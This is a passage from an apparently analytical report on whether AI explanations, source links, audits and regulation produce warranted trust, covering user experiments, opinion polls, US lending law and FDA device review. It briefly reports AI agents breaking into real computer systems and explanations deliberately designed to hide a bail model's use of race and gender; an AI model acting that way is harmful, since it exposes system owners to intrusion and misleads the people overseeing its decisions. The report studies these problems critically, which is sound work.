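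Participants said that 83 percent of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written those explanations after the fact. They said the same of 56.5 percent of the traces. People accepted 87 percent of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36 percent when they found it unhelpful. Their judgments were correct 56 percent of the time with helpful traces and 67 percent of the time with unhelpful ones. Some people may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer. But confusing traces also seem to have made people more cautious, an effect that a summary or a fluent explanation could remove.

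### Links to sources

Companies that make AI search tools often put links beside the answers so that readers can check them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested the effect of these links on 4,927 people representative of US adults. They showed participants real answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The answers had no links, valid links, or links that were broken or invented. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

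Links raised trust, and invalid links raised it as much as valid ones, so a company could gain trust by adding invalid ones. This is much stronger evidence of persuasion without information than the exam experiment, because the sample was large and the answers were the same with and without links. It doesn't show that people believed more false answers, since the researchers varied the links but not the truth of the answers.

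Li and Aral also tested Google's own account of how its AI search works, which mentions "high quality web results". On average it had no effect on trust, but it raised trust among people who said they had never used generative AI. Highlighting the passages the model was unsure about lowered trust. They say that highlighting lowers trust whether the model's confidence is high or low, but everyone who saw confident passages in green also saw uncertain ones in orange, so they never tested highlighting confident passages alone.

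Good sources can still help people who look at them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when the answers came with sources. The researchers had checked that these sources were accurate, so a reader who opened one could discover the AI's mistake. But participants clicked on a source only 22 to 28 percent of the time.

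Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and let them open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. Those who trusted the system less tended to rely more on the documents, while those who trusted it more tended to use its explanations. In a pilot, people had often just read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task and added a time limit to make participants pay attention to it. People who have time to read the evidence may hardly need the system's explanation.

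### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now write a fluent explanation for almost any prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested how much the tone of such explanations affects people's decisions. Their 320 participants predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount, or whether a student would pass a course. All saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70 percent of the time, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

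Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive explanations to make people less accurate, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because people found it overdone. In an unplanned analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

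Overall accuracy can hide this problem. If a system is right 70 percent of the time and an explanation makes people follow it 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 2 points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5), even though they also follow more of its mistakes. Researchers have to look at the wrong predictions separately to see whether an explanation helps people catch them.

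Many studies don't measure decisions. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts of the kind data scientists use to explain models, with and without a description by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the description, people rated their understanding of how the model worked 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale, and their trust in its prediction 0.26 points higher. The gains were largest for people with the least experience of such charts.

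Nobody tested whether participants actually understood the models better. People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. The descriptions also included test results, because Truss and colleagues had told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention improvements in accuracy where the original studies reported them. For a chart showing faults on a circuit board, participants read that such charts had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. That result is a good reason to trust the charts more, but it would have been just as good a reason without the explanation.

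Asking people how much they trust an explanation is also a poor way to detect a false one. Palod and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants saw one explanation at a time and rated answers just as trustworthy when the explanations were unfaithful as when they were genuine.

### When explanations help people catch mistakes

Researchers have known for years that explanations can persuade people to trust an AI system when they shouldn't. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme on explainable AI to help users "appropriately trust" AI systems. But Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether it was right or wrong. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that explanations can be designed to mislead people. They wrote explanations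 that closely matched the outputs of a model for bail decisions but left out its use of race and gender. People familiar with bail decisions were more willing to trust the model after reading them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave a more hopeful account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. In their experiments, in which an AI system helped people solve mazes, explanations reduced overreliance when they made a hard answer much easier to check. A bigger reward for being right also made people rely less on wrong answers. Differences in how easy explanations are to check may help explain why results vary so much between studies. People can see at once whether a route drawn through a maze crosses a wall, but an argument about a physics exam problem may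 take as long to check as the problem takes to solve.

People often don't read AI explanations carefully. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether university students would drop out, then could change their predictions after seeing an AI system's suggestion. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to choose the opposite of the AI's suggestion. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87 percent missed the instruction. In 44.8 percent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

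This behaviour was more reasonable than it sounds. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with what participants had already chosen, so they had little reason to read on. Participants' accuracy also rose from 65.5 percent to 72.3 percent with the AI's help. But the AI was right in 11 of the 15 tasks, or 73 percent, so they would have done slightly better by copying it every time. Those who took more than 20 seconds over their final choice were right less often than those who took under two seconds, perhaps because they spent longer on harder cases.

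Spillner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues made people think before they could accept the AI's advice, for instance by having them decide for themselves first. This reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked it less. A company that chooses its design by customer satisfaction may therefore choose one with which users catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

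Another approach is to tell people what a system gets wrong. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system that assesses photographs of skin lesions. Each participant saw 15 cases with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. Some were told beforehand that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot. Of the five introductions the researchers compared, only this one reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual cases matched the system's performance.

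A warning of this kind can bring average trust closer to a system's accuracy by making people more cautious about every prediction, without helping them spot the wrong ones. Participants' judgments also did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told them which predictions were right. A patient using such an app at home would have the same problem, since they may not find out for months whether a mole was harmless.

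### Giving explanations to experts

Experts could examine the explanations for the public and tell people only whether a system is safe, much as Knowles and Richards propose for documentation. None of the experiments described here tested this whole arrangement, but some researchers have studied how experts use explanations.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) compared experts and lay people using concept bottleneck models. These models first identify features that people can recognise, then base their predictions on those features alone. A user who notices a misidentified feature can correct it and get a new prediction. Experts who could not make corrections agreed with the model 81 percent of the time, although it was right only 70 percent of the time, so they must have agreed with at least 11 of every 30 wrong predictions.

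Experts who could correct the features agreed with the model's original prediction only 66 percent of the time. Their agreement rose by almost 13 percent after they made corrections, and they were more accurate than experts who could not correct the features. Lay people also agreed with the model more after correcting it, but this improved their accuracy only if they had been given an inaccurate model. The researchers suggest that experts treated the model as a second opinion, while lay people followed it when they were unsure.

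A map of suspicious areas also helped the factory inspectors in the study that Truss and colleagues used for their circuit-board chart. They found 93 percent of defects with the map and 82 percent without it, and they worked just as fast. The map showed them where to look, and they knew what a faulty component looked like. Similarly, a nurse could check a patient's oxygen level if the ward system gave it as the reason for a warning, but could not check whether it was the real reason.

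Certifying a whole system is harder than inspecting one circuit board, because experts have to predict how the system will behave in cases nobody has seen. But they have more time than a nurse, and they can test an explanation by changing the inputs. They may also have better tools, although the tools Karvonen and colleagues tested misled an AI investigator about as often as they helped it.

For the public, the important effect of explanations is on the experts' verdicts. In the earlier hospital example, a pass on the lenient test gave the hospital 93.4 percent confidence, but it needed 95.2 percent. If informative explanations let experts reject a third of the unsafe systems that would otherwise pass, the share of unsafe systems passing would fall from 60 to 40 percent, and the hospital's confidence after a pass would rise to 95.5 percent. The hospital could then adopt a system that passed,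 even though none of its nurses or patients had seen an explanation.

Persuasive explanations would have the opposite effect. Suppose they led experts to pass 98 percent of safe systems and 75 percent of unsafe ones. The chance that a system that passed was safe would fall to 92.2 percent, and the hospital would have no way of noticing. If a thousand people each judged an unsafe system for themselves, some would probably distrust it, but if they all relied on one expert who had been misled by a persuasive explanation, they would all make the same mistake.

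## Surveys of trust and records of use

Polls and records of use show that use of AI has grown quickly, while trust in it has stayed low or fallen. This suggests that people don't need to trust AI in order to use it, as the Canadian government says they do. If they did, people who distrust AI would mostly avoid it, and use would grow only as trust grew.

### What people say they want

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 86 percent of American adults support requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, while 9 percent oppose it. Of those surveyed, 74 percent have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who have none. Asked what American companies should do, 30 percent said they should stop developing powerful systems "until their safety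 can be evaluated", and another 47 percent said they should slow down.

The poll came after a summer of reports about AI agents breaking into real computer systems, but Americans were already worried about AI. The share who expect it to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53 percent, barely changed since March. In February, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly. An AP-NORC poll published in October put the figure at 64 percent, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In that poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

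Survey results elsewhere are more mixed. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain. But *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, though concern is high in Western countries. The AI Index, a yearly review of data on AI, similarly found in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) that majorities in most countries say AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, even as nervousness grows.

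Small differences in a question can greatly change the answer. Google reports that 74 percent of people in its global survey are confident in tech companies to oversee AI. Quinnipiac University Poll found that the same percentage of Americans had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders. The two surveys covered different populations, and trusting a company isn't the same as trusting its leaders, but Google also has an obvious interest in its result. Even neutral pollsters get conflicting answers. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, 44 percent of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. When Gottfried and colleagues, also at Pew, asked about confidence in "the U.S. government" to do so, only 25 percent had at least some.

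Many people may not have a settled opinion. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports on a survey that asked people in its member countries how confident they were that government use of AI would achieve each of six good outcomes, such as lower costs and fair treatment. The largest group, 35 percent, had confidence in none of them. But up to a quarter of people gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know, and the OECD warns against reading the results as informed, stable attitudes.

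### Whether assurance would raise people's own trust

Someone can support a safety rule without expecting it to increase their trust in AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked about trust more directly in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Respondents rated eight statements that began "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…", and on average 83 percent agreed. Agreement was highest for a right to keep one's data out of the system (86 percent) and lowest for "it is assured by an independent third party" (74 percent). KPMG sells audits, so the low ranking of independent assurance does not favor the sponsor's business.

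These figures are probably too encouraging. Agreeing commits respondents to nothing, "somewhat agree" counts as agreement, and "more willing" could mean only slightly more. Agreement may also partly reflect worry. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share who said such measures would make them more willing to trust AI rose from 72 to 80 percent. IT-Online reported that people became less trusting over the same period. Gillespie and colleagues think the measures came to matter more because people saw more risk. This explanation makes sense, and it means that a high figure can be a sign of low trust now and need not predict higher trust later.

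A rule also can't reassure people who have never heard of it. In the same study, 83 percent of people knew of no law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. In the Czech Republic only 5 percent knew of one, although the European Union's AI Act had come into force a few months earlier. In Germany the share who considered the rules on AI adequate fell from 41 percent in 2022 to 31 percent in 2024, the year the EU adopted the Act. Most of the Act did not apply yet, and ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, so the drop doesn't show that the Act failed. Still, German support for regulation in 2022 was not followed by higher confidence in 2024.

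Gillespie and colleagues put more weight on the correlation between believing the rules on AI are adequate and trusting AI (r = 0.67). In their statistical model, belief in safeguards and institutions is the strongest driver of trust. Some of this correlation comes from the wording of the questions. One of the four statements about adequacy was that there are "enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable", and agreeing with that is close to saying that you trust the system.

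The influence could also run the other way, with trusting people assuming that good rules must exist. An average of 43 percent agreed with the statements about adequacy, but only 17 percent knew of any rules, so at least 26 percent must have agreed without knowing of any. The model can't settle the direction, because its data come from a single survey and the researchers chose the direction of each effect in advance. The same problem applies to the OECD's finding that confidence in the regulation of new technologies is the best predictor of optimism about government AI.

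Party loyalty also affects confidence in regulators. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 percent between August 2024 and February 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Among Republicans, it fell from 70 to 61 percent. Democrats and Republicans may each have judged the new policies reasonably by their own standards, but a government that publishes a favourable safety test should expect many people to interpret it according to who is in office.

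### How use has grown

North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026) reports that 21 percent of American workers used AI at least occasionally in 2023. By February 2026, half used it at least a few times a year, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026). Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the August figure at 53 percent. A few times a year is infrequent, but 32 percent used AI at least a few times a week and 16 percent used it daily.

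Several pollsters have followed trust and use in the same population, and none of them found the two rising together.

| Source | Population and period | Use | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults, 2024 to 2026 | Chatbot use rose from 33% to 49% | Little or no confidence in AI companies stayed at 59% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | 17 countries, 2022 to 2024 | Employees' use at work rose from 54% to 67% | Fell |
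| Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) | Consumers, since October 2025 | Rose | Fell |

The polls probably underestimate the growth in Americans' chatbot use. In 2024 the pollsters asked people whether they had ever used a chatbot, while in 2026 they asked whether people ever use one. Someone who had tried a chatbot and stopped could say yes only to the first question.

So use can rise without trust rising. Use might have grown faster if people had trusted AI more, and people who trust it do use it more. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), a survey of 1,090 American adults in November 2025, 80 percent of those who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in the information it gives, compared with 20 percent of those who never used it. Multiplying each group's size by the share of it that trusts AI's information gives the approximate make-up of the whole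 population by use and trust.

| | Some or a lot of trust | Little or no trust |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI in personal life | 43% | 20% |
| Never does | 8% | 30% |

So almost a third of users have little or no trust in the information they get from AI. The Canadian government's claim could apply at most to the 30 percent of adults who neither trust AI nor use it, and they may distrust it because they have never tried it.

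NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, but it measured trust only once, so its data can't show which comes first. If use mostly comes first, a free trial would increase adoption more than a certificate would.

Comparisons between countries can't settle this either. In Stanford HAI's plot of countries by trust in AI and use of it at work, India and Nigeria are at the top on both measures, and Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic are low on both. In Gillespie and colleagues' data, 57 percent of people in emerging economies trust AI and 80 percent use it regularly, compared with 39 and 58 percent in advanced economies. The same pattern could appear even if people who trust AI and people who don't used it equally often within each group of countries. Something else, such as more AI training in emerging economies, could raise both figures. The OECD survey shows that national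 averages can mislead. People who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust in government are not reliably more optimistic.

Asking non-users for their reasons is more direct. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60 percent of Americans who don't use chatbots cited lack of interest as a major reason, but 54 percent cited concern about their personal information and 45 percent cited distrust of chatbots' accuracy. This is the best evidence in these surveys that distrust keeps people from using chatbots, and an audit could address both privacy and accuracy. However, people could give several major reasons, and many who distrust chatbots may also have no interest in them. About two thirds of non-users said they were unlikely to use one within a year.

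At work, distrust seems to matter much less. Of the employees who never use AI, 58 percent told Gillespie and colleagues that it wasn't helpful or necessary for their job, and only 12 percent said they didn't trust it. Never-users were 27 percent of all employees, so if those who mentioned distrust all started using AI, the share of employees who use it would rise from 73 to about 76 percent. The gain would be somewhat larger in the United States and a few other rich countries, where 15 to 20 percent of never-users mentioned distrust. The chatbot survey's format may explain part of the contrast, because it asked about each reason separately, which prompts people to agree with reasons they wouldn't have raised themselves.

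None of these surveys asked hospitals or banks why they had turned down a particular system, so the surveys don't refute Amodei's claim that opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes work. Finance has the second-highest rate of daily AI use among the industries Gallup tracks, at 29 percent, but a banker who uses AI to draft emails may still not let it approve loans.

### Why people use what they distrust

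Much of what people do with AI has low stakes. North State Journal describes a 70-year-old Home Depot worker who asks an AI assistant roughly once an hour about products customers want to know about. A wrong answer there usually wastes a little time. If a right answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes twenty, the assistant is worth using when it is right more than two thirds of the time, so a worker who thinks it is wrong one time in four should still use it. The hospital in the earlier example needed to be more than 95 percent confident.

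Users can also check many answers themselves, but two in three employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Some of these people say they distrust AI but act as if they don't. They may trust their own judgment instead, since Morning Consult found that most consumers trust themselves to use AI.

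Low stakes don't fully explain why people use AI, since a fifth of American adults get medical advice from chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that people use them to make diagnoses and understand lab results, and that nearly all of these users find the information helpful. Patients can tell whether an explanation was clear and quick, but often not whether it was right. They may therefore be using chatbots for medical advice more than is warranted, and a certificate that encouraged more use could do harm.

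Employers make some of the decisions about AI use. Gallup found that in organisations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently. This too is only a correlation, as managers may support AI more where it is more useful. But half of the employees in Gillespie and colleagues' study felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI, which is a reason to use it without trusting it. The benefits are also easy to notice. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing.

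People sometimes have little choice about using AI. Search engines put AI summaries above their other results. In the United States, 60 percent of adults say they read these summaries and 49 percent say they use chatbots, so at least 11 percent read the summaries without using a chatbot. Someone applying for a public benefit may have even less choice about whether an AI system processes the application.

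### Private use and political permission

Trust in AI might affect two decisions. The first is whether people use AI themselves, such as by asking a chatbot a question or trying a tool at work. The second is whether they are willing to let governments and companies use AI in high-stakes settings, build data centres and work under lighter rules. A person who uses a chatbot every day can still vote against building a data centre.

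Young Americans use chatbots more than older Americans do, yet Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society and themselves. Some data do link use with optimism. In NORC's survey, 66 percent of daily users thought AI would make society better, compared with 19 percent of people who never used it. But young adults' views suggest that developers can't count on popular products to win political support.

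Assurance could probably do more to win public approval of AI's use in society than to persuade people to use it themselves. People who use AI see the results for themselves, and those who don't seldom stay away only because of distrust. Voters deciding whether an AI system should assess benefit claims or guide a weapon have little experience to go on, and they say they want independent checks. In Gillespie and colleagues' data, belief that the rules are adequate had a correlation of 0.64 with approval of AI's use in society and 0.45 with people's own use, so it shared about 41 percent of the variation in approval and 20 percent in use. These correlations support this view only weakly, because the objections to their correlation with trust apply here too.

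The effect assurance could have on trust depends on what people object to. It is most likely to help with high-stakes government uses, because people doubt things that auditors can examine. In the OECD survey, 43 percent were confident that AI would give them better-tailored services, but only 35 percent expected fair treatment and 32 percent expected the government to protect their personal information. Such doubts can be well founded. In the Netherlands, the government wrongly accused 26,000 families of fraud after an algorithm disproportionately targeted people with dual nationality or migrant backgrounds. A good audit might have stopped that system, and the public would have been right to withhold permission until someone had audited it.

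Data centres have become an issue in major American election campaigns, but a safety evaluation of a model doesn't measure a data centre's effect on the environment. Among people worried about their jobs, successful assurance could even reduce political support for AI. Fortune quotes a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry about AI is losing work to self-driving trucks, and proof that the trucks were safe would bring that loss closer.

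Assurance is also unlikely to persuade the public to accept lighter rules, at least if companies provide it themselves. The 86 percent who want independent standards are asking for a rule, and most Americans don't trust the people who would vouch for their own products. If voluntary tests did calm voters, they could weaken demand for a law that would make the tests strict. The 30 percent who would halt development until someone can evaluate the systems might be easier to win over, but their opposition ought to harden if an evaluation finds that a system is dangerous.

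Researchers could test whether public approval of an AI system responds appropriately to who tested it and what they found. They could tell several thousand people about a plan to use AI for benefit claims and randomly vary what they read about it: no audit, a test by the vendor, an independent audit that the system passed, or one that it failed. Approval should be highest after the independent pass and lowest after the failure. If mentioning an audit raised approval even when the system had failed, governments could win approval for bad systems by announcing that they had checked them.

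## What regulators ask for in lending, medicine and EU law

Unlike voters who tell pollsters they want independent checks, regulators can require evidence and penalise companies that don't supply it. Amodei argues that opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes work. If he is right, we would expect regulators to ask for explanations of how AI systems reach their decisions. US lending law requires explanations, but only modest ones. US medical regulators care more about how well a device works. The European Union (EU) asks for some explanation and some evidence of performance, but usually lets developers assess their own systems.

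### Reasons for refusing a loan

Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, have required US lenders to tell consumers why they were refused credit. Once an application is complete, a lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or say how to get them. Under the text of the rule, which BankersOnline reproduces, a lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low.

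The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, publishes an official commentary on it. *Comment for 1002.9* says that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that the lender can't leave out a principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The factor may even have no obvious connection to repaying a loan, as with the age of the applicant's car.

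*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, a 2026 paper, interprets this as requiring explanations to be faithful to the model. One of its arguments is that the law exists partly to prevent discrimination. If a lender could give any plausible reason, it could refuse someone because of race and cite their savings as the reason.

Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage application that scored 165 points on a simple scorecard, where 200 is a pass. The figures are invented.

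| Factor | This applicant | Average, applicants who barely passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 25 | 60 | 65 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| Payment history | 45 | 50 | 75 |
| Savings | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Size of deposit | 35 | 25 | 35 |
| Total | 165 | 205 | 250 |

The CFPB accepts two methods of choosing the reasons, and any other method that gives similar results. The bank can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who barely passed, which here are debt and time in the job. Or it can compare the applicant with everyone who applied, which gives debt and payment history. The bank understands its scorecard perfectly, but the second reason still depends on which comparison it chooses, so knowing a model's whole mechanism wouldn't settle which reasons are the principal ones.

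A machine-learning model has no points to compare. A common solution is Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the factors that produced it. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) suggests using them to tell applicants why a lender declined them.

Suppose the bank's model puts the applicant's risk of default at 12 percent, compared with 4 percent for a typical applicant, and the bank refuses anyone above 8 percent. Suppose also that the two applicants differ only in debt and time in the job. If the typical applicant had this applicant's debt, the risk would be 7 percent. With this applicant's short time in the job instead, it would be 5 percent, and with both it would be 12 percent. Debt therefore adds 3 points if the bank changes it first and 7 if it changes it second, an average of 5. Time in the job adds 1 point or 5, an average of 3. The averages add up to the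 8-point gap, and the notice would list debt first and time in the job second.

The bank can do this without mechanistic interpretability, by running the model on altered applications. It can check the reasons the same way. With typical debt, the applicant's risk would have been 5 percent, and with a typical time in the job, 7 percent. Either change would have led the bank to approve the mortgage, so both reasons are real.

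In a real model with hundreds of overlapping inputs, the result can depend on how the bank groups them. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) warns that a lender may have trouble complying if explanations vary a lot each time it recalibrates its model. The CFPB's position was that lenders may use after-the-fact methods like this one but must be able to validate their accuracy. In the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), examiners reported that some car lenders had not done so, although some of their models had more than a thousand inputs.

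This finding suggests that the law doesn't keep opaque models out of lending, since these lenders had adopted complex models without first making sure that their stated reasons were right. The CFPB doesn't reveal how many lenders it examined, so the finding doesn't show how common this was.

Amodei's claim is more convincing for a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and letters and then recommends refusal. Such a model has no fixed list of factors, and the reasons it gives may be false. Interpretability might help find the real ones. But the bank could instead use the model only to extract the applicant's income, debts and employment dates, and then put these into a scorecard. The bank would have to check the extraction for errors, but the reasons for a refusal would come from the scorecard. So the law is an obstacle to only some ways of using AI for mortgages.

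Even an accurate reason is limited evidence that the model deserves trust. It may help an applicant notice that the bank has counted a debt they already paid off, but a bank can also accurately report why a badly designed model made a bad decision.

### What bank supervisors expect

Federal pressure on lenders has eased since these examinations. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), in which it had told lenders that an algorithm's complexity didn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. Lenders still have that duty because it comes from the Act and Regulation B.

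The CFPB also changed Regulation B in 2026. According to Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026), the amendments affect liability for disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm to a protected group, even if unintended. This change may matter more than the circular's withdrawal. In the earlier examinations, CFPB staff found that credit card lenders' models contributed to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. For most of the models, they also found alternatives that appeared to reduce the disparities while predicting about as well. A refused applicant can't detect such disparities from even an accurate notice, because they appear only across many applicants.

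Bank supervisors also want banks to manage model risk, the risk of losing money because a model is wrong or misused. In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which recommends that banks examine a model's design, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it. It mentions measures of interpretability and benchmarking against other models as ways to examine the design. A bank can therefore follow the guidance without explaining a model's internals.

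The agencies say they won't criticise a bank just for failing to follow the guidance, though they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. One of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use these.

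In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for assessing how banks use "Super Intelligence" (its new term for AI), including in credit decisions. The OCC suggests that banks base their controls on what could go wrong rather than on how sophisticated the system is. A simple program that can move money, for example, may be riskier than an advanced model that drafts internal documents. The framework creates no new requirements and leaves banks' legal duties unchanged (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). It lists explainability among many factors a bank could consider.

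A bank that wants to use a language model to decide mortgage applications therefore has a clear duty to applicants but only optional advice on how to test the model. A bank that hesitates may be unsure what its examiners will accept, and better interpretability wouldn't resolve that uncertainty.

### How the FDA authorises AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many medical AI systems before companies can sell them. Its list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 the year before, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. None of them used generative AI. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that about 76 percent were for radiology. Radiology is a natural place to start because hospitals have large archives of digital images and developers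 can often compare a model's answer with a later diagnosis.

Most of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. When the list had 1,247 devices, 96 percent had used this route, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. Companies with a new kind of device can use a different route, and the riskiest devices need the strictest review. A 510(k) clearance often doesn't require a new clinical trial, so a company can get one without showing that patients live longer or recover faster.

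AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes the FDA's summary of its review, which covers a device's overall safety and effectiveness and whether its studies were diverse enough for the intended use. The diversity check might have caught the auditors' mistake of testing the ward system on younger patients. The summary doesn't mention explanations of how a device reaches its answers.

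A trial of an early AI device shows how useful performance data can be. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 patients at 10 primary care sites to test a system that examines retinal photographs for diabetic damage and gives a result without a specialist. The system detected 87.2 percent of the people who had more than mild damage and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the others.

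A clinic can use these figures to estimate how the system will perform on its own patients, which it couldn't do from an explanation of one photograph. If 100 out of 1,000 patients have the disease, the system will catch about 87 of them, miss 13, and refer about 84 people who don't need a specialist. About half of its referrals will be necessary, and about one in 64 of the patients it clears will have the disease.

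The FDA publishes summaries of safety and effectiveness but leaves out most of what companies submit, according to Carey in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. So a hospital with unusual patients may still have to ask the vendor for details or run its own test.

Explanation has one formal role. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device if the doctors can review the basis for its recommendations and needn't rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. Where it does apply, an explanation can replace the FDA's review. This is risky because doctors might read an explanation that is merely persuasive and think they had checked the recommendation.

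### Whether explanations help with individual patients

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that doctors can't use current methods to decide whether to trust a prediction about a particular patient. Their main example is a heat map on a chest X-ray, which highlights the areas that most influenced a model's diagnosis of pneumonia. The map doesn't show which features in those areas the model used. The doctor may assume that the diagnosis was based on a cloudy patch in the lung, when it was based on the outline of the heart or some quirk of the X-ray machine.

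Ghassemi and colleagues fear that doctors will fill this gap with whatever reason would have convinced them. The researchers would rather rely on thorough validation in varied groups of patients. Doctors already accept some drugs on this basis, and prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works. The researchers still think explanations can help developers and auditors look for faults across many cases.

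One reply is that a doctor can't learn from validation which predictions are wrong. If a system is right for 90 percent of patients, the doctor still has to decide whether this patient is one of the other 10 percent. A heat map could help with that decision without explaining the model's reasoning. A radiologist who sees healthy tissue in the area the map highlights has a reason to doubt the prediction. A similar map helped the factory inspectors described earlier find more defects.

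A second reply is that explanations can reveal faults that a good average score hides. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found that models for detecting COVID-19 relied partly on features outside the lungs, such as text markers on the X-rays. But the models also did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals, so testing there would have revealed that something was wrong. The explanations helped to show what it was, which is the role that Ghassemi and colleagues already give them.

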